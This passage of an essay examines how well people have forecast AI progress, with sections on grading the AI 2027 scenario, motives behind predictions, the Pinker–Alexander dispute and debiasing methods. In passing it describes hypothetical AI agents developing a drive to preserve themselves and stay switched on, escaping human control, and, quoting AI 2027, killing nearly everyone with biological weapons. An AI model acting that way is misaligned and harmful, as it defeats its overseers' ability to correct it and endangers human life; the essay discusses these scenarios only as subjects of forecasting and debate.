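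That average covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. It also predicted that a company would be valued at $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. But OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The forecast of how much AI would speed up research scored poorly, mainly because the starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that the scenario came out before a METR trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

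The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, while treating all 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had mostly kept to schedule. The project preferred the lower average, but people grading their own work have many such choices to make.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd adds that *AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely, while their median dates were later. A forecaster who thinks 2027 is the most likely single year, but sees a long tail of later possibilities, should expect events to move more slowly than the scenario more often than not.

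In November, however, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had calculated a less than 4 per cent chance of this, even using their most aggressive model. They all now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

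The scenario had looked too fast on most measures, but it was too slow on one that matters a great deal to its argument. But METR's figure is a rough estimate for a single company, and nobody can yet score forecasts for 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance at under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting and that others were only now responding to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

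Other enthusiasts' forecasts failed outright. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and a programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his own system would achieve general intelligence by the end of that year. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but if the Navier–Stokes proof holds, AI solved one about nine months after his deadline. His forecast would then be far closer than that of the researchers who said 2054, but it still counts as wrong because the deadline had passed.

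### Why the forecasts missed

Sorting the results by how fast things changed, and by how strange the forecast sounded, gives a first look at the causes.

| | Sounded ordinary | Sounded strange |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fast | Revenue of AI companies: too low | Olympiad gold, unsolved mathematics: too low |
| Changed slowly | Hydrogen, carbon capture: too high | Machines smarter than any person by 2025: too high, among enthusiasts |

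The errors differ between the rows of the table, not between the columns as they should if strangeness were the main cause. People underestimated whatever changed fast, including revenue, and overestimated what changed slowly. But this pattern comes partly from sorting the questions by outcome. Even without bias, anyone who makes middling forecasts will be too low on the questions where the most happened and too high on those where the least did. A fair test would have to sort the questions by what people knew when they made the forecast.

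Neglect of exponential trends, which also appeared in the experiments on continuing a series of numbers, fits the revenue forecasts well. It also fits an error that Todd found in his own reasoning. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, but he had expected something more like 10 to 12. He explained his early forecasts mainly by uncertainty about the trend. Progress had sped up after 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is ordinary caution. The tournament's participants were evidently able to imagine steep growth, since they expected carbon capture to reach dozens of times its actual level.

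A mistake about one number can also make a forecast badly wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Scott Alexander's account of how this happened to a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She had assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, relying mainly on a study of a fairly easy task. The true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 3.7 and the second by 243. Absurdity bias probably doesn't explain Cotra's error, since she took powerful AI seriously enough to build a detailed model of its arrival.

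The best explanation for the difference between superforecasters and experts in 2022 is that superforecasters had learned caution from slow-moving questions. They earn their title largely on questions about politics and world events, where the safest answer is often that little will change. That would explain why they expected slower progress in AI than the experts did and were more accurate on climate technology. It doesn't explain why the experts also underestimated AI, or why Steinhardt's experts underestimated it by more than his forecasters did. The superforecasters' caution also doesn't seem permanent. By the spring of 2026, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

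The gap between benchmarks and real effects may have misled people in another way. Someone who correctly expects offices and shops to look much the same next year may also expect test scores to change little, though scores can rise quickly without changing any office. Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and little going on at once. This explanation fits the forecasts about jobs and economic growth but not those about revenue, which measures what people pay for AI outside the laboratory and grew faster than even the enthusiasts expected.

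Strangeness may still have contributed to the most striking misses, such as the 2.3 per cent chance given to Olympiad gold and the forecast of 2054 for unsolved mathematics. Both achievements seemed to require a gifted human, but both were also hard to predict from existing trends, so a forecaster without absurdity bias might have underestimated them too. The response to o3 is evidence against a stubborn form of the bias, at least among enthusiasts.

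### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could give the same numbers different labels to test whether forecasters underestimate AI progress because it seems strange or because they neglect growth. They would show everyone the same rising figures, telling half the forecasters that these were the hours of work an AI system can do alone and the other half that they were the hours a new battery can power a drone. A computer would continue both series by the same random rule, and everyone would know this, so the label would carry no information. Equally low guesses from both groups would mean that forecasters were neglecting growth, while low guesses from only the AI group would mean that its members were reacting to the label.

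To test for learned caution, the same researchers could give some superforecasters several months of practice on fast-moving questions with prompt feedback, and others the same practice on slow ones, before both groups forecast AI. To detect confusion between benchmarks and real effects, they could ask each person to predict a benchmark score, and then how much paid work AI would be doing if the score turned out to be, say, 90 per cent. Someone who got the second answer right but the first wrong would have understood the economy better than the technology.

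The monthly panel's data may already allow another check. If panellists who raise their forecasts in one survey tend to raise them again in the next, they are updating too slowly on the evidence. The institute could then compare questions with equally clear trends to see whether panellists update more slowly when an independent group of readers finds the results strange.

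## Interests, hopes and charges of bias in the dispute over AI

Scores measure how far forecasts missed but not what the forecasters wanted to be true, and both sides in the dispute over AI have theories about that. Critics say that people who warn of catastrophe are selling a product or flattering themselves, and some of those people say that sceptics are in denial. These charges rarely come with evidence. The most direct test of whether people predict dates for AI that suit their hopes found no sign of it, and the surveys that seem to show self-interest have innocent explanations. Experts also start from such different premises that they would disagree even if none of them cared about the answer. A motive is still a reason to give someone's claims less weight, but often a weaker reason than the accuser supposes.

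### Dates within a lifetime

The man with the nerve disease could benefit greatly from a cure in 2045, but he would be dead by 2095. If his hopes affect his predictions, we would expect him to predict a cure within his lifetime. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed this pattern among colleagues who expected people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They tended to predict that this would become possible at about the time they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and in 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern after both of them. The Maes-Garreau claim is that people predict a technology they long for will arrive just before the end of their expected lives.

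The claim is easy to test because it ties dates to ages. If it is right, a thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty should give a date a little under 50 years ahead, and a sixty-five-year-old a date a little under 15 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Where they could work out a predictor's age, they compared the predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. The dates clustered by distance from the time of writing, with over a third of predictors putting human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and did not cluster just before the predictors' expected deaths.

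*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) offers a rougher test, based on a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. If the Maes-Garreau claim were right, younger researchers should have given later dates, but seniority did not predict the answers. The region where researchers had studied did. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in about 30 years, compared with about 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Differences in expected lifespan cannot plausibly explain that 44-year gap.

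Both tests could have missed a looser form of wishful thinking, in which people want only to see the technology at some point in their lives. A forty-five-year-old with this wish would be content with a date 20 years away, but one who says 20 years out of habit gives the same answer. Only old predictors' answers can separate the two explanations, and there are few old predictors. Many people in these samples may also have feared human-level AI or been indifferent to it. A date 20 years away is also attractive for reasons unrelated to death, because it is soon enough to win attention and far enough off that nobody will check the prediction for a long time.

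Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the large recent expert surveys. It would be uninformative for forecasters who expect AI to surpass the best researchers in 2027, since nearly all of them can expect to be alive then. It could still work for those who predict a date near 2050, because a 30-year-old will probably live to see that year and a 70-year-old probably won't.

### Other people's jobs

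In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, 65 per cent of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work now done by humans within 50 years. Yet 80 per cent of workers expected their own job to still exist in its present form. Readers have often taken this as proof that people exempt themselves from changes they expect for everyone else.

The two answers are consistent, however. Suppose that machines will take a third of all jobs and that nobody knows which. Each worker's job then has a two-thirds chance of surviving, so every worker would be right to say that hers will "probably" survive. By that standard, 80 per cent isn't high. A worker also knows the awkward details of her own job, such as the customer who will only deal with her, but not those of other people's jobs. This could make her too confident about her own job, or too ready to assume that other jobs will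 go, even if she has no wish to believe that hers is safe.

Pew found a similar gap in two 2025 reports. Of American adults, 64 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 32 per cent of workers expected it to lead to fewer job opportunities for themselves. Again, both expectations could be right, because the total number of jobs can fall without most workers losing opportunities. To find a bias, researchers would have to ask for probabilities and compare, for example, chemists' estimates for chemists' jobs with those of equally well-informed outsiders.

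AI researchers seemed to make the same exception for themselves in 2016. Grace and colleagues asked them about four occupations, and they gave a later date for the automation of AI research than for lorry driving, shop work or surgery. They may have been protecting their self-image, as the chemist does. But their other answers in the survey show that such dates are unreliable. Researchers gave a median of 45 years until machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years until machines would be able to take over every occupation, though the two events are nearly the same. If a change of wording can move a date by 77 years, a late date for one's own occupation is weak evidence of a motive.

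Opinion in the industry has since moved the other way. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that coming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If AI researchers had been protecting their jobs in 2016, it is odd that they stopped when the threat came close. But their interests may also have changed, since a researcher who holds shares in the company that owns the machines may gain more from automating his job than he loses.

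### Who expects AI to do good

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 57.5 per cent expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 69.8 per cent of the superforecasters and 42.0 per cent of the public. The superforecasters were the most hopeful even though most of them don't earn their living from AI, so financial interest may not be the only reason the experts were more hopeful than the public.

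Most of the experts, 68.4 per cent, expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships. That was almost the same as the public's 66.7 per cent, while only 50.9 per cent of superforecasters agreed. Someone defending their field out of self-interest would be unlikely to concede that it will harm friendship and love.

People also enter a field because they already believe in it. A student who thinks AI will cure diseases is more likely to study it than one who thinks it will ruin her country, so experts would be more hopeful than the public even if working on AI never changed anyone's mind. Experts may also have seen useful applications that other people haven't. Researchers could distinguish these causes by questioning students before they choose a subject and again ten years later. If the students' hopes rose only after they acquired a stake in AI, and rose more than those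 of equally knowledgeable people without one, self-interest would be the better explanation.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the survey. In 2024 Pew asked Americans and AI experts much the same question, and found 56 per cent of the experts positive and 17 per cent of the public. The experts' figure is close to the institute's, but the public's is 25 points lower. The two samples of the public probably differ, and so do the answers people could choose from, so it is risky to infer a particular motive from a gap of 15 or even 39 points.

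### What experts know and what they assume

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the other cluster saw AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. If sincerely held, these expectations are enough to explain why one group dismisses the danger and the other fears it, without assuming that either has a motive for its view.

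The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field's figures on familiarity with it are inconsistent. The summary gives 21 per cent as the share of experts who had heard of the idea, but one table implies that at least 37 per cent knew something about it. On either figure, most of the experts knew little or nothing about a main argument in the dispute.

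Ignorance may therefore explain some of the scepticism, but the scepticism could also have come first. A researcher who finds the danger far-fetched has no reason to learn its vocabulary, while one who fears it will read widely about it. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field wrote to replied, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so sceptics can accuse them of ignorance too.

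Field's data give little support to the idea that money explains the disagreement. People in industry agreed somewhat more than academics that warnings are overstated (an average of 3.57 against 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5), but only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The camps also overlap by at least a fifth of the sample, since 43 per cent thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

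Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of questionnaire answers. They used a group of language models to extract conclusions and the premises behind them from what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On the danger to human existence, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and judged that 82 per cent of the pairs actually contradicted each other. For AI's effect on employment, the share was 37 per cent.

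Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are one such pair. LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the danger is overstated, while Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They differ over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to answer each new attack with a new defence, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine and says there would be no second chance. Koçak and colleagues trace most of the disagreement across the debate to different forecasts and beliefs about causes, and little to disputes about current facts.

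This shows that a difference in premises is enough to explain the dispute, but it doesn't rule out a role for motives. A motive may have led speakers to their premises, and evidence constrains them least in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. The method also hides one sign of motivated reasoning. In 76 per cent of cases the speaker had left out at least one premise, and the models supplied it on the assumption that the argument was meant to be coherent. A speaker who had jumped to the conclusion he wanted would therefore look more coherent than he was. Koçak and colleagues say that they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

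### Pinker and Alexander

People worried about AI have long accused others of denial. In an essay for Time in April 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark likened the response to AI to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and television hosts laugh off an approaching comet. He wrote that the most influential reactions had been denial, mockery and resignation. The film's audience knows that the comet is real, so the comparison presupposes that the danger from AI is real too, which sceptics dispute.

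The most prominent quarrel of this kind is between Scott Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Freitas-Groff replied that year, in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), that many mistaken predictions in the past can't justify dismissing all such worries. In 2022 Pinker discussed GPT-3, an early language model, with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander by its abilities.

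By 2023 Pinker was also criticising the people who held the view. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces, he accused them of a "bad epistemic habit" of starting from a few assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. A conclusion does become less probable with each uncertain step it depends on, and anyone can check a particular argument for this weakness. Pinker also remarked that the group shared members with the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by calculation, but this adds nothing to his objection.

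In September 2026 Alexander, provoked by some of Pinker's posts, challenged him to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people who fear AI do so because they are male, are untrustworthy because they live unconventional lives, and are paranoid. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He denied attacking Alexander personally but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a report by The Decoder, wrote in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist") that Pinker also admitted underestimating how capable language models would become. He named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents as dangers he takes seriously.

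Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's earlier judgements. By Alexander's account, in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker had found it implausible that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. In 2023 he pointed out that a model could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. Later models soon solved problems like these.

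If Pinker is right four times in five when he calls an advance in AI implausible, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If he is right only half the time, the chance is 12.5 per cent, about 16 times as high. That ratio overstates the evidence against his reliability, because Alexander chose the cases and all three depend on whether larger models would go on improving. But a fair reader should still give less weight to Pinker's sense of what AI will be unable to do.

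Pinker's record on that question is weak evidence for or against his other arguments. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' test scores. This is a good reply to Pinker's first point, since it shows that the abilities rise together, but it doesn't address his point about learning. A system that is better at everything may still have to wait months for the result of an experiment.

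A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* had noticed another gap years earlier. Pinker had mocked the idea that a machine would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", but the usual argument is about instrumental convergence and doesn't require any such lust. The commenter thought Pinker hadn't read the argument, which Field's survey would also suggest. That explanation doesn't depend on any theory about his motives.

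Each man also appealed to the audience's sense of the absurd. Alexander, who in 2022 had objected to people who answer a live dispute only with mockery, wrote that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and asking "Really? Really?" after every sentence. He did then answer Pinker's arguments. Pinker (2026) opened the first part of his long reply of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with the same two words, followed by a passage in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The passage comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write.

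The passage does sound absurd, and it is very improbable, as any story with so many details must be. But its improbability counts only slightly against the broader claim that AI might somehow cause human extinction, to which Alexander has given odds between one in five and one in three. Pinker adds that 2027, then six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year. In the scenario, AI overtakes people that year, but the killing in the passage he quotes happens in 2030.

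In a satirical verdict on the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker as calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". Michael Vermeer of RAND makes a related complaint in the Los Angeles Times piece *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), calling predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. If humanity went extinct, nobody could score either Alexander's forecast or one that put the chance close to zero, so Pinker's criticism applies equally to both.

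### Are the warnings advertising?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* called the claims laughable and offered two explanations: cynical marketing and the gratification of believing that one's work decides the fate of humanity. It also pointed out that most people who issue such warnings keep building the technology.

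The marketing theory has some logic, since a product that might end the world must be powerful, and investors like powerful products. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, makes a more careful version of the point in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He says that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers "essentially free publicity" with their warnings, though he grants that most of them meant well.

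The order of events is evidence against marketing as the original motive for the warnings. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, says that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety, before they had anything to sell. Elon Musk and Sam Altman first discussed OpenAI as a safer rival to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. These founders seem to have entered the field because of what they already believed, but this doesn't show that the companies keep repeating the warnings for the same reason.

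Staying in a job building AI is weak evidence that someone is insincere about its dangers, because sincere and insincere people would both tend to stay. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but will arrive anyway may believe it is better to build it carefully than to leave it to others. That belief is convenient for a person with a large salary, which is a reason to examine it.

Some warnings are legal precautions rather than advertisements or confessions. The Los Angeles Times column also mentions a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic told potential investors that its work could pose existential risks to humanity. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, since investors can sue over a concealed danger. Lawyers can easily include such a warning whether or not they believe it.

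### Self-regard and the demand for apocalypse

Others think the motive is vanity. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men who make things the rest of us can't understand, and have come to believe it themselves. On this view, enthusiasts and people who predict doom are hard to tell apart, because both claim that AI is powerful. Vanity is a plausible motive, since Thaler's subjects favoured news that flattered them. But it can motivate anyone, including critics, who may enjoy being the only ones who weren't fooled.

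Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) attributes fear of AI to the audience for predictions of doom. Over the last few generations, people have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and none has. The essay concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply, but it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

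The record of failed predictions of catastrophe is a base rate, and a sensible listener should lower her prior because of it. But for predictions of human extinction, that record has an extreme selection effect. Anyone alive to count them will find that they all failed, whether the danger each time was one in a million or one in five. Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence because people survive to record them.

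In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the inventor and lecturer Jerry Kaplan gives a third explanation, calling extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people worry about mainly because films have shown it to them for years. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also calls it a science-fiction trope, and suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see how much more plausible the claim becomes. Experiments show that people find an outcome likelier after imagining it. But the same films may lead others to dismiss the danger because it sounds like a film, which is why the lawyer laughed.Swapping the phrases measures how a claim feels, and "save humanity" is also much more pleasant than "destroy humanity".

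Much of this argument is now about groups. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described an "identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future dangers. By October 2026 Zvi, in *AI #189*, thought that opponents of AI safety had made attacking everyone connected with it their main strategy. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls one form of this the Weirdo Argument, in which people dismiss the warnings because many of those who give them are odd. He says he may be biased because he knows some of these people and gives money to their causes.

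Singal was answering a column by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who contrasted the worried group with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, and as Singal points out, hardly anyone has more to lose from a panic. But Newport did make a good point that doesn't depend on anyone being odd. He said the group's members have always talked about AI this way, so their alarm isn't a sign that they have seen new evidence. If ten people reach a view separately and each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is about 58, but it is only 1.5 if nine of them took the view from the tenth.

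### What a motive is worth as evidence

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will escape human control, and then hears someone warn that it will. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely that speaker was to give the warning if it is true, and how likely if it is false. The chances in this table are invented.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if it is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | The listener's 20% becomes |
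|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who gains by it | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
| An outsider with no stake | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| An executive who loses by it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |

An executive who gains from a warning would probably give it even if the danger weren't real, so it is weak evidence. One who loses from it would rarely give it without a strong reason, so statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Likewise, when Huang says there is no cause for panic, the listener should lower her estimate of the danger only a little, because he would probably say so whether or not there was.

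Even a self-interested warning raises a listener's estimate of the risk. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" is a reason to give the warning little or no weight, but never a reason to believe the opposite. That would require the speaker to be more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true.

It can be hard to say which row a speaker belongs in. A warning that may attract investors to an AI company also attracts regulators. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that after Coxon's resignation Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with 20-year prison sentences. When Wang wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, he was advertising his industry's product, but he also said that the whole industry would probably have to change course. That could hurt Meta, or help it if it is behind its rivals and wants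 them to slow down.

Resignations seem the clearest case of a statement against interest, and Noahpinion lists several, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Coxon's. But news of a resignation can mislead. Suppose that AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and that in a given year one in 1,000 would resign in protest if the danger were small and five in 1,000 if it were large. A particular researcher's resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 5. But the chance that at least one of the 5,000 resigns is over 99 per cent even if the danger is small, so the headline "AI researcher resigns over safety" has a ratio of about 1. The number of resignations is better evidence, because about five would be expected if the danger were small and 25 if it were large.

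A resignation also shows only that the person is sincere. How much weight others should give a sincere belief depends on what the believer knows, and Coxon was a junior researcher who had been at Anthropic for a few months. Surveys give a broader view of opinion in the field. According to Noahpinion, the median AI researcher in a large survey published in 2024 put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent. Many such researchers work at universities and have no AI product to advertise, though worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

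A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take a claim on the speaker's word, but not when they can check it themselves. Pinker's point that knowledge requires experiments would be just as strong or weak if Alexander had made it, and nobody's salary affects the arithmetic of a growth trend. But when a company describes what an unreleased model did in the company's own tests, outsiders can't check the claim, so the company's interest in the answer matters a great deal. Most arguments about AI contain both kinds of claim, so a charge of bias is useful only if the accuser says which premise listeners have been taking on trust.

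An argument may also mislead even if each part of it is sound because, as Kunda argued, motives can influence which evidence people choose. A listener who knows that the engineer stands to gain should therefore check the successful experiments he cites and also ask him, or preferably the chemist, about the ones that failed.

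## Methods for reducing the two errors

The best-tested remedy for one-sided thinking is to consider the opposite. A listener who hears about an engineer's successful experiments and then asks a chemist about the failures is using a simple form of it. Psychologists have also found that less than an hour of training in probability makes people better at forecasting political events. But nobody seems to have tested either method on radical claims. In one long attempt to settle such a claim by discussion, the two sides disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

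### Imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways to correct people's habit of looking harder for faults in studies whose conclusions they dislike. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Asking the question reduced the bias more. A second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality, gave the same result. Materials that simply made the opposite possibility more obvious also worked better than telling people to be fair. They tested about 150 people in all.

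The appeal to fairness probably does little because, as Kunda observed, people reasoning towards a conclusion already feel they are being fair. The question gives them something definite to check. Suppose the chemist reads that a robot laboratory failed in seven of its ten attempts to make a compound, and she takes this as proof that such laboratories don't work. If it had succeeded seven times, she would have objected that ten attempts are too few and that one compound proves nothing. Both objections apply equally to the failures.

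Axt and To (2024) reviewed experiments of this kind in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* and judged the method widely successful. It has reduced hindsight bias and people's overconfidence in their answers to trivia questions. In one version, people guessed a quantity such as the weight of a grand piano, then made the guess they imagined someone who disagreed with them would make. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than when they imagined someone who agreed with them.

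The review also reports that, in experiments on whether a taste for risk makes someone a better firefighter, thinking of an alternative explanation helped people only if they found it believable. The lawyer who laughs at machine research may therefore gain nothing from imagining that it will happen, because he finds it absurd. Axt and To mention that the method may work by making people less certain, so that their judgments move towards the middle. If so, it would help someone who is overconfident, but could harm the judgment of someone who has correctly given a perpetual motion machine almost no chance.

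The effects can also be small. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment on anchoring (the pull of an initial figure on later judgements) in which participants rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Those who considered the opposite put their chance of using the supplier again at 68 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others. The effect size, d, was about 0.3 on this and two other measures, with no clear difference on the rest. The three positive results were statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test.

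### An hour of training in probability

American intelligence agencies sponsored four yearly forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, with questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in these tournaments in which researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course and left others untrained. The course covered base rates, averaging several estimates, changing a forecast by the right amount after new evidence, and common biases.

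They measured accuracy by the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared gap between each probability and what happened. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Saying 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
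| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These effects are roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of the spread between forecasters, which is good for an hour's work. They look more modest as probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 54 per cent to the correct answer scores 0.42, and one who gives it 56 per cent scores 0.38.

Random assignment makes it likely that the course caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which part of the course did. In the last tournament, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used. Forecasts for which they ticked comparison classes, meaning base rates from similar cases, averaged a penalty of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for the forecasts that untrained people explained. But forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and they may have done so mostly on easy questions. Forecasts for which they ticked "other perspectives"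 did worse than average, perhaps because people look for other views when a question is hard.

The questions in these tournaments also had answers within months. The chemist can take the same course, but nobody knows whether it would improve her forecast for 2046. Skill in forecasting doesn't always transfer to new subjects. Axt and To cite weather forecasters, who state the chance of rain with remarkable accuracy but were more overconfident than university students on general knowledge questions.

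### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

People who disagree about a claim that can't be tested for decades might still agree on what earlier evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had revealed large disagreements about the danger from AI. It recruited 22 people, 11 sceptical of the danger and 11 concerned about it, for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

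Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

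The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates, and the discussion did not cause all of that change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. The rest of the change may also have had other causes, since no comparison group spent the eight weeks without an opponent.

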